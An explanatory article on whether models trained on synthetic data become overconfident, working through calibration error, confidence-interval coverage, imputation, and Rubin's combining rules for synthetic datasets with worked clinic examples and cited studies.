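# Does training on synthetic data make models overconfident about the real world?

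## What overconfidence means for a model trained on generated data

Synthetic data are records, labels or text that come from a model or simulator, called the generator, instead of from observation. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 1993 proposal by the statistician Donald Rubin. The original purpose was to protect privacy. A hospital, for example, could publish invented records that resemble its real ones and keep the real ones to itself. AI developers now use synthetic data mostly to get more training data, or better suited data, than they can collect.

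Statisticians warn that a naive analysis, which treats generated records as real observations, tends to make analysts too sure of their results. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) identify two causes in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*. The naive analysis ignores the uncertainty that the generator adds, and a generator of the wrong form can distort the tails of a distribution, where the rare cases lie.

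It is less clear that a neural network inherits the problem when it trains on generated text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and answers, made its confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, and that synthetic examples worsened the effect. *It's All Training* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. A model pretrained only on synthetic text declined to answer questions about 67% of the entities outside its source material, while a web-trained model declined 7%. These results can both be right, because the first study compared probabilities with accuracy and the second counted how often a model refrained from guessing. "Overconfident" has at least three meanings here, and reducing one kind of overconfidence may not reduce the others.

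### Kinds of synthetic data

A generator can supply anything from a single label to a whole dataset. For example, a generator fitted to a table of real patients can produce records of new, artificial ones. A language model can also rewrite a real web page as a tutorial or a set of questions and answers, so that most of the facts come from the page while the wording and emphasis come from the model. In other datasets, the inputs are real and only the labels are synthetic, as when a neural network fills in a diagnosis that nobody recorded.

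Simulators supply training data in fields where real examples are scarce or expensive. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, give robotics and telecommunications as examples of such fields, and digital twins (virtual replicas of a real environment) as an example of such simulators. A model's answers can also end up in its successor's training data, sometimes without anyone planning it. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, say that 31.5% of US hospitals had already put generative AI into clinical workflows. The notes it drafts go into the same records that developers use to train later medical models.

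Synthetic training data can run to trillions of tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a language model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models' training data, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data "a standard component in training large language models" and have released 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text.

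Companies that keep their training data private are less specific. Anthropic (2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the sources for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. For the earlier Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists language models, vision-language models and speech-to-text models as generators of synthetic data, including some Anthropic models that are not on the market, but does not give the amount of synthetic data.

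### Probabilities that are too extreme

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its predictions come true. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, illustrates this with ten predictions, each made with 0.7 confidence. If seven are correct, the model is calibrated at that confidence level. If only four are correct, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.3, and it is overconfident in the most familiar sense.

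Most models give many different confidences, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{T}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $T$ is the total number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. In the example with four right answers, all ten predictions fall in the same bin, so the ECE is $|0.4-0.7|=0.3$.

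The absolute value in the formula is easy to overlook. Pavlovic also works through nine predictions in five equal bins, two of which stay empty:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.67 |

The ECE is about 0.104. About a quarter of that comes from the middle row, where the model was right more often than its confidence implied. An underconfident model can therefore have a high ECE too, so establishing overconfidence also requires knowing whether confidence was above or below accuracy.

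Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on how many bins the researcher chooses. *V-ECE* (2026) describes the usual estimate as biased and inconsistent, and says it tends to be too high. A small difference in ECE between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

### Error bars that are too narrow

People also use data to estimate fixed quantities, such as the average age of a population or the effect of a drug. The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation across many repetitions of the study, each with a fresh sample. For the mean of $n$ independent observations with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Its coverage is the share of such intervals, across many repetitions, that contain the true value, which should be 95%.

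Coverage is different from bias, which is the amount by which an estimate exceeds the true value on average. An estimate can be right on average and still come with an interval that is much too short. Statisticians do not always check coverage. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, reviewed one volume of a journal and found that, among simulation studies of how well a method estimates some quantity, 59 of 64 reported bias and 39 of 63 reported coverage.

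Decruyenaere and colleagues show that synthetic data can give nearly unbiased estimates with overconfident intervals. They treated 45,222 people from a census dataset as the whole population, drew a sample of 5,000, fitted a generator to it and produced 5,000 synthetic people. They then computed the mean age with an ordinary 95% confidence interval, as if the synthetic people were real, and repeated the whole process 200 times. With Synthpop, a statistical package that builds records one variable at a time, the average estimate differed from the true mean by just 0.03%, but only 83.5% of the intervals contained the true mean.

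CTGAN, a neural-network generator for tables, did far worse. Its estimates were off by 1.58% on average, which still sounds tolerable, but coverage fell to 12.18%. The naive standard error was about a sixteenth of the spread that the estimates really had from one repetition to the next. (A correction for the use of a single synthetic dataset brought Synthpop's coverage up to 95% and CTGAN's only to 13.2%.)

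None of this would show up in a calibration test. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares predictions about individual cases with their outcomes, and doesn't measure how precisely we know a population mean.

### Rare events with too little probability

Rare cases barely affect averages over many predictions. Pavlovic gives the example of ten animals: seven cats, two dogs and a toad. A model that always predicts "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though it misclassifies both dogs and the toad.

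A medical model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still never diagnose a rare disease, whatever the symptoms. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 900 are healthy, 90 have a common infection and 10 have a rare disease. A model gives every patient the same probabilities, which are 0.9 for healthy, 0.1 for the infection and 0 for the rare disease. Its top prediction, healthy, is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients, which matches its confidence of 0.9, so its ECE is zero.

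Checking calibration separately for each diagnosis would reveal the mistake, but only as a gap of 0.01 between a predicted frequency of 0 and an actual frequency of 0.01. That looks negligible next to the gaps researchers usually worry about. But log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, is infinite for any of those ten patients.

He and colleagues observed something close to this when they trained medical language models on the output of earlier ones. This practice can lead to model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy over successive rounds. By the fourth generation of synthetic radiology reports, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports, though the model may still have given them some probability. The rate of false reassurance, where a model produces a reassuring report that misses serious disease,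 tripled to 40%.

The reverse is also possible. A model might assign appropriate probabilities to rare diseases but be far too confident when distinguishing between common infections.

### Randomness in the world and ignorance about it

A forecaster may give a probability of 0.5 because the outcome is as random as a coin toss, or because they don't know enough to make a better forecast. Simeone and Romano use the standard names for these two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the irreducible randomness in how the data arise, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about that process, which more relevant data can reduce.

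One way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to fit several models that are all plausible given the data and see whether they agree. Suppose two such models both give an event a probability of 0.5. The uncertainty is then all aleatoric. Now suppose one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is still 0.5, but each model is nearly certain, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from not knowing which model is right. Simeone and Romano measure this epistemic part as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, where entropy is a standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The difference is 0 bits in the first case and about 0.92 bits in the second, out of a possible 1. They add that the measure is meaningful only if the models have a suitable form to begin with. If all the models share the same mistake, their agreement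 doesn't show that they are right.

Synthetic data can distort either kind of uncertainty. A generator whose patients are too similar understates the randomness in the world. If the synthetic data comes from only one of the two disagreeing models, nearly all the outcomes go the same way, and a new model trained on them gets no evidence from them that the other candidate was equally plausible. Generating more records makes this worse because the new model treats them as extra evidence. They reduce ignorance only if the generator adds knowledge from another source.

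### A hundred patients

A small example illustrates all of this. Suppose a clinic has taken a measurement from $n=100$ real patients, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the mean is then $10/\sqrt{100}=1$, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 either side of the sample mean. Someone then fits a generator to those 100 measurements. The simplest choice is a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the sample. The generator produces $K$ synthetic datasets, each containing $N$ records.

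With $K=1$ and $N=10{,}000$, a naive analysis gives a standard error of about $10/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$, and the interval shrinks to a tenth of its former width although nobody has examined a new patient. Predictions about individuals need not get worse, because the synthetic patients still have a standard deviation of about 10, so it remains roughly true that 95% of patients lie within 19.6 of the mean.

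Suppose instead that the generator gets the mean right but makes patients too alike, with a standard deviation of 8, which is a fifth too small. The range that should hold 95% of patients then extends only 15.7 either side of the mean, and if real measurements follow a normal distribution, it holds about 88% of real patients. The error is much larger at the extremes. About one real patient in 740 has a reading more than 30 above the mean, compared with about one synthetic patient in 11,000, so these readings are about fifteen times rarer in the synthetic data.

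## Why one synthetic dataset hides its own error

In the clinic example, the naive interval shrank to a tenth of its width even though nobody had examined a new patient. Survey statisticians have long known a milder form of this mistake from imputation, in which they fill in missing values with plausible ones so they can analyze an incomplete dataset with ordinary methods.

### Filling in missing values

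Suppose the clinic saw 100 patients but its machine failed for 50 of them. A statistician fits a normal distribution to the 50 real readings, draws 50 more from it and averages all 100. The standard deviation is still about 10, so the usual formula gives a standard error of $10/\sqrt{100}=1$.

The true standard error is about 1.58. If the real readings are 2 too high on average, the invented ones will also be about 2 too high, so they can't offset the error as 50 new patients might. The mean of the real readings has a variance of $10^2/50=2$. The random draws, which make up half of the final average, add another 0.5 to the variance, and the square root of 2.5 is 1.58. A nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about 78% of the time. Leaving the gaps empty would have given a standard error of 1.41, so the imputation made the estimate slightly less precise, even though it appears much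 more precise.

The same thing happens with laboratory data. In *A Bayesian framework for multivariate differential analysis*, adding one imputed replicate to two real measurements of a protein fragment lowered the variance of the estimate, although nobody had repeated the experiment. This artefact created "the illusion of increased information".

Some early methods for handling missing data already avoided counting a filled-in value as a real observation. In *Historic overview*, part of a textbook on missing data, Stef van Buuren describes a 1930 method by Allan and Wishart for estimating a missing observation. They told users to fill in the estimate and then deduct one degree of freedom for it. In 1977 the statistician Fritz Scheuren was working on missing incomes in a US Census Bureau survey. He noticed that nobody could properly calculate the variance once the Bureau had filled them in,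 and asked Donald Rubin for help. Rubin observed that a single imputed value could not be correct in general, because even a good model leaves each missing income uncertain. He proposed filling in the gaps several times, drawing new values each time, to see how much the results varied.

Arthur Dempster and Rubin warned in 1983 that imputation is seductive and dangerous, because a filled-in table looks complete and its users can forget that it isn't. Imputation can fairly be called making up data only if someone then analyses the imputed values as if they were real.

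A wholly synthetic dataset is the extreme case of imputation, in which a model has filled in every value. Rubin made this connection in a 1993 proposal. According to *Inference with Imputed Data*, privacy researchers usually call such imputations synthetic data. In *Practical data synthesis for large samples*, Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2016) point out that the real values behind a synthetic dataset, unlike missing data, were available to fit the generator, although the analyst can't see them. They use this difference to derive a correction that works with a single synthetic dataset.

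### The square-root correction

Let $\mu$ be the true mean, $\hat\mu$ the mean of the fitted generator and $\bar s$ the average of the $N$ records it produces. The error of the synthetic average has two parts:

$$\bar s-\mu=(\hat\mu-\mu)+(\bar s-\hat\mu)$$

The part $\hat\mu-\mu$ is the generator's own error. If the generator's mean equals the mean of the $n$ real records, this error has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The part $\bar s-\hat\mu$ comes from drawing a limited number of records and has variance $\sigma^2/N$. The luck of the draw has nothing to do with which patients the clinic happened to see, so the variances add:

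$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1+\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

A naive analysis includes only $\sigma^2/N$, so the correct standard error is the naive one times $\sqrt{1+N/n}$. Decruyenaere and colleagues prove the same result for any estimate whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ on real data, including means and ordinary regression coefficients.

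For the clinic, with 100 real patients and a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives the following:

| Generated patients | Naive standard error | True standard error | Nominal 95% intervals that contain the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.32 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 1.049 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 1.005 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 2% |

Generating more patients improves the estimate, but its actual standard error never falls below 1, the standard error from the real patients alone. The naive standard error keeps falling anyway. The mistake hardly matters with 10 generated patients, but with a million the naive interval almost always misses the true value.

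The right factor also depends on how the generator works. Some statistical generators create records from parameters drawn at random from the range that the real data make plausible, rather than from the best-fitting parameters. The random draw adds another independent error of variance $\sigma^2/n$, so for one dataset Raab and colleagues replace $1+N/n$ with $1+2N/n$.

Both versions need large samples and real data that came from the same kind of model the generator uses. Raab and colleagues consider the second condition "highly unlikely to be exactly true" outside simulations. They supply synthetic extracts from restricted British census studies, and users develop and test code on these before running the final analysis on the real records.

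### Simulated patients and a census

Decruyenaere and colleagues tested the correction on an invented disease, so they knew every true value. Each patient had an age, a disease stage, a biomarker level, a treatment and an outcome. The researchers drew a sample of patients, trained several generators on it, produced the same number of synthetic patients and estimated 17 quantities, such as the mean age and the effect of treatment on death. They did this 200 times at each of five sample sizes, from 50 to 5,000 patients. Besides Synthpop and CTGAN, they tried TVAE, a neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them, and Bayesian networks, which are statistical models of how variables depend on one another.

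With $N=n$, the true standard error should be $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, times the naive one. For mean age, their results imply these multiples:

| Generator | 50 patients | 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Synthpop | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| CTGAN, tuned | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| CTGAN, default settings | 3.0 | 22 |
| TVAE, tuned | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| TVAE, default settings | 2.9 | 7.0 |

Synthpop ends up close to the theory. For the neural generators, the naive error bar becomes more misleading as the data grow. This also produced false discoveries. The researchers tested whether mean age differed from its true value, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With naive standard errors it did so more often, and the correction restored a rate of about 5% only for the statistical generators. (Honest error bars also made real differences harder to detect, especially in small samples.)

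Their census experiment, with $n=N=5{,}000$, tests this more closely. If the true standard error is 1.41 times the naive one, a nominal 95% interval extends only $1.96/1.41=1.39$ true standard errors either side of the estimate, so it should contain the true value 83.4% of the time. With synthpop, the intervals for mean age contained the true value 83.5% of the time. Agreement this close is partly luck, since with 200 repetitions chance alone could easily move the figure by two or three points. But the naive standard error was also 29.0% too small, and the predicted shortfall was 29.3%.

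The square-root correction restored full coverage for mean age, but for the effect of age on income it raised Synthpop's coverage only from 70.5% to 87%. Synthpop generates age first, by resampling real ages, and income last, from all the synthetic variables before it, so errors in earlier steps can carry over. The square-root factor can therefore be too small even for a statistical generator.

The correction barely helped for CTGAN, because it multiplies the naive standard error by only 1.41, and the true standard error is about sixteen times the naive one.

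### Why the correction fails for neural generators

The derivation assumed that the generator's mean is as accurate as the mean of the real sample. This is exactly true of a normal distribution fitted to the clinic's readings, because its mean is the sample mean. CTGAN's mean doesn't have to match the sample mean. CTGAN learns by producing records that a second network is trained to distinguish from real ones, and its developers limit how closely it can fit the data so that it doesn't memorise the real records.

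Such restrictions, called regularisation, reduce random error but add some systematic error. The balance that produces the most convincing records may not be the best one for estimating mean age or any other particular quantity. Decruyenaere and colleagues call the leftover error regularisation bias. The formula $\sigma^2/n$ doesn't include it, and there is no general expression for its size.

This extra error also shrinks too slowly as datasets grow. The usual formula divides by the square root of the number of records, so with a hundred times as many real and generated patients, the naive standard error falls to a tenth. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) estimated how fast the true error falls. For mean age from CTGAN with default settings, the true error with $n$ records was roughly proportional to $n^{-a}$, with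 $a$ estimated at 0.01 but plausibly anywhere from $-0.16$ to $0.18$. At 0.01, a hundred times as much data reduces the true error by only about 5%, so the ratio of the true error to the naive one grows more than ninefold.

A single synthetic dataset can't show this variation, because it comes from one trained generator. *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?* shows part of it. For each original dataset, the researchers trained 100 generators built from decision trees and drew 20 synthetic datasets from each. This separates the randomness of training from the randomness of drawing records, but all 100 generators were trained on data from the same people, so an unlucky sample affects all of them. *Synthetic health data in Canada* cites a study by El Emam and colleagues in which combining at least ten synthetic datasets gave more consistent estimates than using one.

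An estimate can be badly wrong even when its standard error is about right. In the simulated disease, older patients were more likely to die. The tuned CTGAN lost almost all of this relationship. With 5,000 patients, the estimated effect of age on death was 98% too small on average. The naive standard error was only 1% too small, so a wider interval based on the true spread would not have helped. The researchers suspect their tuning procedure, which scored how well each variable matched the real data but ignored the relationships between variables. CTGAN's records scored 0.988 out of 1 on that measure.

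### Adjusting the records for one analysis

No general formula covers the neural generator's extra error, so the 2024 study removes that error from the records. To correct a mean age, the data holder first generates a very large number of records, perhaps a million, to find the generator's own mean. If that is 52.3 and the real patients average 50, the data holder subtracts 2.3 from every synthetic age. The generator's mean then equals the sample mean, as the square-root correction requires. For a regression coefficient, the data holder adjusts the synthetic outcomes in a similar way.

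In 250 simulations at each sample size, the adjustment raised the exponent for mean age, normally 0.50, from 0.01 to 0.50 with CTGAN and from 0.21 to 0.47 with TVAE. Coverage for the mean was close to 95% at every sample size. Coverage for the effect of a treatment on blood pressure reached 95% with TVAE but still fell short with CTGAN.

Decruyenaere and colleagues also tried the method on a trial of aspirin in 19,285 stroke patients, whom they treated as the whole population. Across 15 samples of 500 patients, the intervals from unadjusted synthetic data missed the true difference in death rates 7 times, while those from adjusted data never missed it.

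This is good evidence that the excess error is avoidable, at least for simple quantities. But the method requires access to the generator and the real data, and the analysis must be known in advance. Its mathematics also applies only to quantities that vary smoothly with the whole distribution, such as means and regression coefficients, and not to predictions for individual cases. It is therefore more useful to a hospital publishing a table than to a developer training a predictive model.

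### Larger tables and newer generators

The tests used small tables and fairly old generators, so the results may not apply well to current ones, as Decruyenaere and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test language models or diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. They expect the same problems in those models, because no training goal can give the best balance for every quantity at once.

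The objection applies to only part of the error. A generator whose only information comes from 100 patients can't bring the standard error of the mean below 1, however well it is designed. The error above that minimum, which made CTGAN's true error 22 times the naive one, could well be much smaller in a better generator.

*Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (2026) compares a language model with an older generator of CTGAN's general type. It tests how well each reproduces the ranking of four methods by how accurately they estimate a treatment's effect. Across five settings, 26 of 30 pairs of methods were in the right order with the language model and 23 with the older generator. This is encouraging for anyone choosing a method, but the order can be right even if every interval is too short.

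*Beyond Distributional Fidelity* (2026) examines whether data from TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, preserves treatment effects with up to 30 background variables. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 records and generated datasets of 3,000. At these sizes, the naive standard error would be too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1+3{,}000/2{,}000}$, or about 1.58, even with a perfect generator.

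With the right generator and analysis, confidence intervals from synthetic data can have close to their stated coverage. In *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (2025), a method designed for synthetic data gave coverage of about 92% to 97% for logistic regression coefficients when Synthpop generated the data. The samples had 200 or 500 real records and an equal number of synthetic ones.

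### From imputation to training

All this concerns people who estimate a quantity from synthetic records. The argument that a model trained on them inherits the problem has three premises:

1. Ordinary training counts every record equally, whether it is real or generated.
2. The more records a model counts, the more certain it becomes about what it has learned.
3. Generated records contain no information about the world beyond what the generator learned from its $n$ real records.

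A model fitted to $N$ generated records therefore behaves as if it had been fitted to $N$ real ones, so its uncertainty estimates are too small when $N$ is much larger than $n$.

Training methods commonly give synthetic records the same weight as real ones. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe methods that add up the squared prediction errors on real and synthetic records without distinguishing between them. Developers can avoid this by giving synthetic records less weight.

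Generating more records can make a model more certain without adding evidence. Suppose three of the clinic's 100 patients had an unusual combination of symptoms, and all three had an infection. To limit overconfidence, a model might use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome before calculating a proportion. It would then estimate the next such patient's chance of infection as $(3+1)/(3+2)=0.8$. A generator that copies the raw proportions produces about 300 such patients among 10,000, all infected. The same model trained on those records gives $301/302$, or 0.997. The two imaginary cases now have almost no effect because the calculation counts three real patients as 300.

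If the generator had applied Laplace's rule itself and marked only 80% of the 300 as infected, the new model would be overconfident in a different way. Its estimate of about 0.8 would be reasonable, but its standard error would be about 0.02, when three patients justify about 0.16. So by the argument from imputation, we should expect error bars that are too narrow, but probabilities that are too extreme only if the generator's output already leaves out the uncertainty in its estimates.

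This premise describes neural networks less well. They usually have no error bars for what they have learned, and their developers often average the loss over records, so extra records don't automatically outweigh the regularisation. Developers may also stop training when performance on real test data gets worse. How much a network's confidence rises with $N$ therefore has to be measured.

The claim that generated records add no information is weakest when the generator learned from much more data than the user has. In the square-root formula, $n$ is the number of records used to train the generator, which may be larger than the user's own sample. Decruyenaere and colleagues compare 200 synthetic records from a generator trained on 100 real ones with 200 from a generator trained on 100,000. By the formula, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 1.73 in the first case and 1.001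 in the second. A clinic with 100 patients could learn a lot from the second generator. Abdel-Azim and colleagues also accept that synthetic data can increase the effective sample size when the generator is correct and accurately estimated.

But the extra data have to come from the right population. Suppose the generator learned from 100,000 people elsewhere, whose average reading is 2 higher than that of the clinic's patients. With 10,000 generated records, the naive standard error is 0.1 and the true one is 0.105, but the estimate is off by about 2, or twenty naive standard errors. Its interval practically never contains the clinic's true mean. The average of the 100 real patients, with a standard error of 1, would usually be closer to it.

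With a language model, it is hard even to say what $n$ is. The training text may contain thousands of independent reports about a common infection and none about this clinic's patients. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) avoids having to know how much data the generator saw by measuring its errors on earlier tasks with known answers, such as past opinion surveys, and using those errors to set the width of new intervals. The new task must resemble the earlier ones closely enough for the generator's past errors to be a fair guide.

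## Rubin's combining rules and what they require of a generator

Rubin's older approach needs only more synthetic data, whereas the method in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* needs past tasks with known answers. The data holder releases $K$ synthetic datasets instead of one, and the analyst runs the same analysis on each. A combining rule then turns the $K$ results into one estimate, their average, and one variance. The variance is harder to calculate, and statisticians use three formulas for it, depending on how much of the data is real.

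### Three formulas for the variance

Each dataset gives an estimate and a naive variance, which is the square of the usual standard error. Let $U$ be the average of the $K$ naive variances, and let $B$ be the variance of the $K$ estimates around their own average. For missing data, Rubin's rule for the total variance $T$ is

$$T=U+\left(1+\frac1K\right)B$$

*Why and when multiple imputation works*, another part of van Buuren's textbook, explains the terms. $U$ is ordinary sampling error, which would exist even if no values were missing. $B$ is the extra uncertainty from the missing values, and $B/K$ accounts for the random error from using only a few imputations. The book's example is a regression of body mass index on age with $K=10$. For the effect of age, $U$ is 0.906 and $B$ is 0.238, so $T=0.906+1.1\times0.238=1.17$. The missing values account for about 22% of $T$.

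The rule also corrects the variance in the earlier example of the clinic whose machine failed for 50 of its 100 patients. There $U=1$, and with suitable imputations $B=1$ as well. With a very large number of imputations, $T$ is therefore 2, the same variance the clinic would get by leaving the gaps empty and averaging the 50 real readings.

When every value is synthetic, the formula changes. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin (2003), in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation*, derived the rule

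$$T=\left(1+\frac1K\right)B-U$$

Some agencies keep the real people in a dataset and replace only some of their values. The US Federal Reserve Board, for example, replaced sensitive amounts of money in its Survey of Consumer Finances. For such partly synthetic data, Reiter (2003), in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*, derived a third rule:

$$T=U+\frac BK$$

### Where the minus sign comes from

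The clinic with 100 real patients and a standard deviation of 10 shows why subtracting a sampling variance gives an accurate error estimate. Suppose the generator produces $K=5$ datasets of 100 records each.

The mean of the real readings has a variance of $10^2/100=1$. For each dataset, the generator first draws a mean that is plausible given the real readings, then draws 100 patients around it. Each step adds a variance of 1 to the dataset's average, so $B=2$. The naive variance of each average is $U=10^2/100=1$. The rule gives $T=1.2\times2-1=1.4$.

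Adding up the sources of error directly gives the same answer. Chance variation in which real patients the clinic saw contributes 1. After averaging, the five drawn means contribute $1/5$, and the five sets of drawn patients contribute another $1/5$.

The analyst needs the first of these contributions but can't see the real data. That contribution appears only in $B$, mixed with the noise from drawing records. $U$ measures that noise, so $B-U$ recovers the variance of the real mean, and adding $B/K$ for the limited number of datasets gives the rule. This is essentially the derivation that Raab and colleagues give. Earlier accounts are less direct. *Significance tests for multi-component estimands from multiply imputed, synthetic microdata* (Reiter, 2004), for example, describes a data holder who fills in the whole unsurveyed population and then takes a sample from it. Raab and colleagues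 show that the derivation doesn't need such a population, and that sampling from it isn't the underlying reason for subtracting $U$.

With missing data, the same real readings appear in every completed dataset. If they are too high, they are too high in all of them, so this error doesn't show up in $B$ and the rule has to add $U$. Using the missing-data rule on fully synthetic data counts the error twice, while pooling all 500 records as if they were real leaves most of it out:

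| Method | Variance | Standard error | Nominal 95% intervals that contain the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic rule | 1.4 | 1.18 | 95% |
| Pooling 500 records as real | 0.2 | 0.45 | 54% |
| Missing-data rule | 3.4 | 1.84 | 99.8% |

Partly synthetic data still contain the original people, so $U$ is a fair estimate of the real sample's variance, and the variance formula only adds $B/K$ to it. For the clinic this formula also gives 1.4, but only because each synthetic dataset is as large as the real one. With 1,000 records in each synthetic dataset, $U$ is 0.1 and $B$ is 1.1. The fully synthetic rule gives the correct variance of 1.22, while the partly synthetic rule gives 0.32.

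Reiter tested the effect of using the wrong rule. In each of 5,000 simulations he drew 100 values, replaced 20 of them at random and made five datasets. With the partly synthetic rule, 94.5% of the intervals contained the true mean, the same share as with the real data. The missing-data rule gave 96.7%. The fully synthetic rule gave a negative variance every time, because 80 of the 100 values were identical in all five datasets and $B$ was only about 0.35.

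The right rule can still produce negative variances, because five estimates are too few to measure $B$ precisely. In the clinic example this would happen about 20% of the time with $K=5$ and about 3% with $K=20$. Raab and colleagues found that handling negative variances lowers coverage, and they prefer the correction for a single dataset where its conditions hold. Still, the rule works reasonably well when the generator's model is correct. In Reiter's 2004 simulations, a test of two regression coefficients with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had a rate of 7.2% with five fully synthetic datasets and 5.6% with twenty.

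### A fresh draw for every dataset

The clinic's generator drew a new mean for each dataset. If it had used the best-fitting mean every time, the five averages would differ only because of which patients it drew, so $B$ would be 1 and the rule would give $T=1.2\times1-1=0.2$.

That is exactly the result of pooling all the records as real. The two match whenever $B=U$, because the rule then reduces to $U/K$. The true variance is 1.2, six times as large. An analyst who applies the rule to data from a fixed generator is therefore, on average, just as overconfident as one who pools the records as real. The missing-data rule is less affected. In the example with 50 missing readings, $B$ would fall from 1 to 0.5, and with many imputations about 91% of nominal 95% intervals would contain the true mean.

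To meet the condition, the data holder can work out which parameter values are plausible given the real data and draw one set at random for each synthetic dataset. Alternatively, they can resample the real patients with replacement for each dataset, refit the generator to the resample and generate from that. With either method, the spread between datasets reflects uncertainty about the generator's parameters.

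However, *Inferentially valid partially synthetic data* argues that partly synthetic data don't need fresh draws, and Raab and colleagues extend this to fully synthetic data if the analyst would use the same method on the real records. With a fixed generator, $U+B/K$ gives the clinic the correct value, $1+1/5=1.2$. But $U$ stands in here for the variance of the real mean, and the two match only because the real and synthetic datasets are the same size. If the sizes differ, the analyst has to rescale $U$, which requires knowing $n$.

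A released language model has one fixed set of parameters, so however many datasets it generates, they differ only through random sampling. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more probable, makes the datasets differ more. But the user chooses the temperature, and it doesn't depend on how much the model learned about the subject. At a temperature near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, however little evidence it was trained on.

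Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested language models as a way to fill in missing survey answers. For each of 140 questions from a US opinion panel, they took 500 respondents and deleted half of the answers. They filled the gaps five times, estimated how the opinion related to political ideology each time, and used Rubin's missing-data rule to combine the results. Of the methods they compared, only predictive mean matching, a standard statistical method, drew new parameters for each round.

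Its intervals had about 95% coverage when answers were missing at random or when whether an answer was missing depended on ideology, and 88% when it depended on the answer itself. Intervals from language models that saw only a respondent's characteristics had 60% to 78% coverage. The best model in the main comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reached 88% to 91% when the prompt also contained 100 similar respondents' real answers.

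Holtdirk and colleagues traced the shortfall to biased estimates when they repeated the experiment 100 times for two questions with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The intervals were wide enough for the variation in the estimates. This suggests that adding the missing parameter draws would not have fixed the problem on its own, although two questions can't settle the matter for every model.

A fixed generator can still be used to estimate how much the real mean would vary if the study were repeated. In the clinic example, its five averages have a variance of 1, the same as the variance of the real mean. The bootstrap works this way, with an analyst who has the real data simulating repetitions of the study to see how much the estimate varies. *Generative modeling for the bootstrap* (2026) shows that neural generators can give valid bootstrap confidence intervals under certain conditions, including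 for some estimates where ordinary resampling fails. The simulated studies have to resemble repetitions of the real one, including in size, so the method doesn't help someone who has a language model's output but doesn't know how much relevant text the model was trained on.

### When the generator and the analyst disagree

Fresh draws are not enough if the person who builds the generator and the person who analyses its output make different assumptions. In 1994 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng called such a pair "uncongenial". *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective* (Xie and Meng, 2017) gives the exact conditions for congeniality. The analyst's calculation must correspond to some Bayesian model, and that model must predict the missing values just as the generator does. For example, if both people assume a normal distribution, they are congenial when the analyst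 computes the mean, but not when the analyst computes the median to guard against outliers, because the median corresponds to a distribution with heavier tails.

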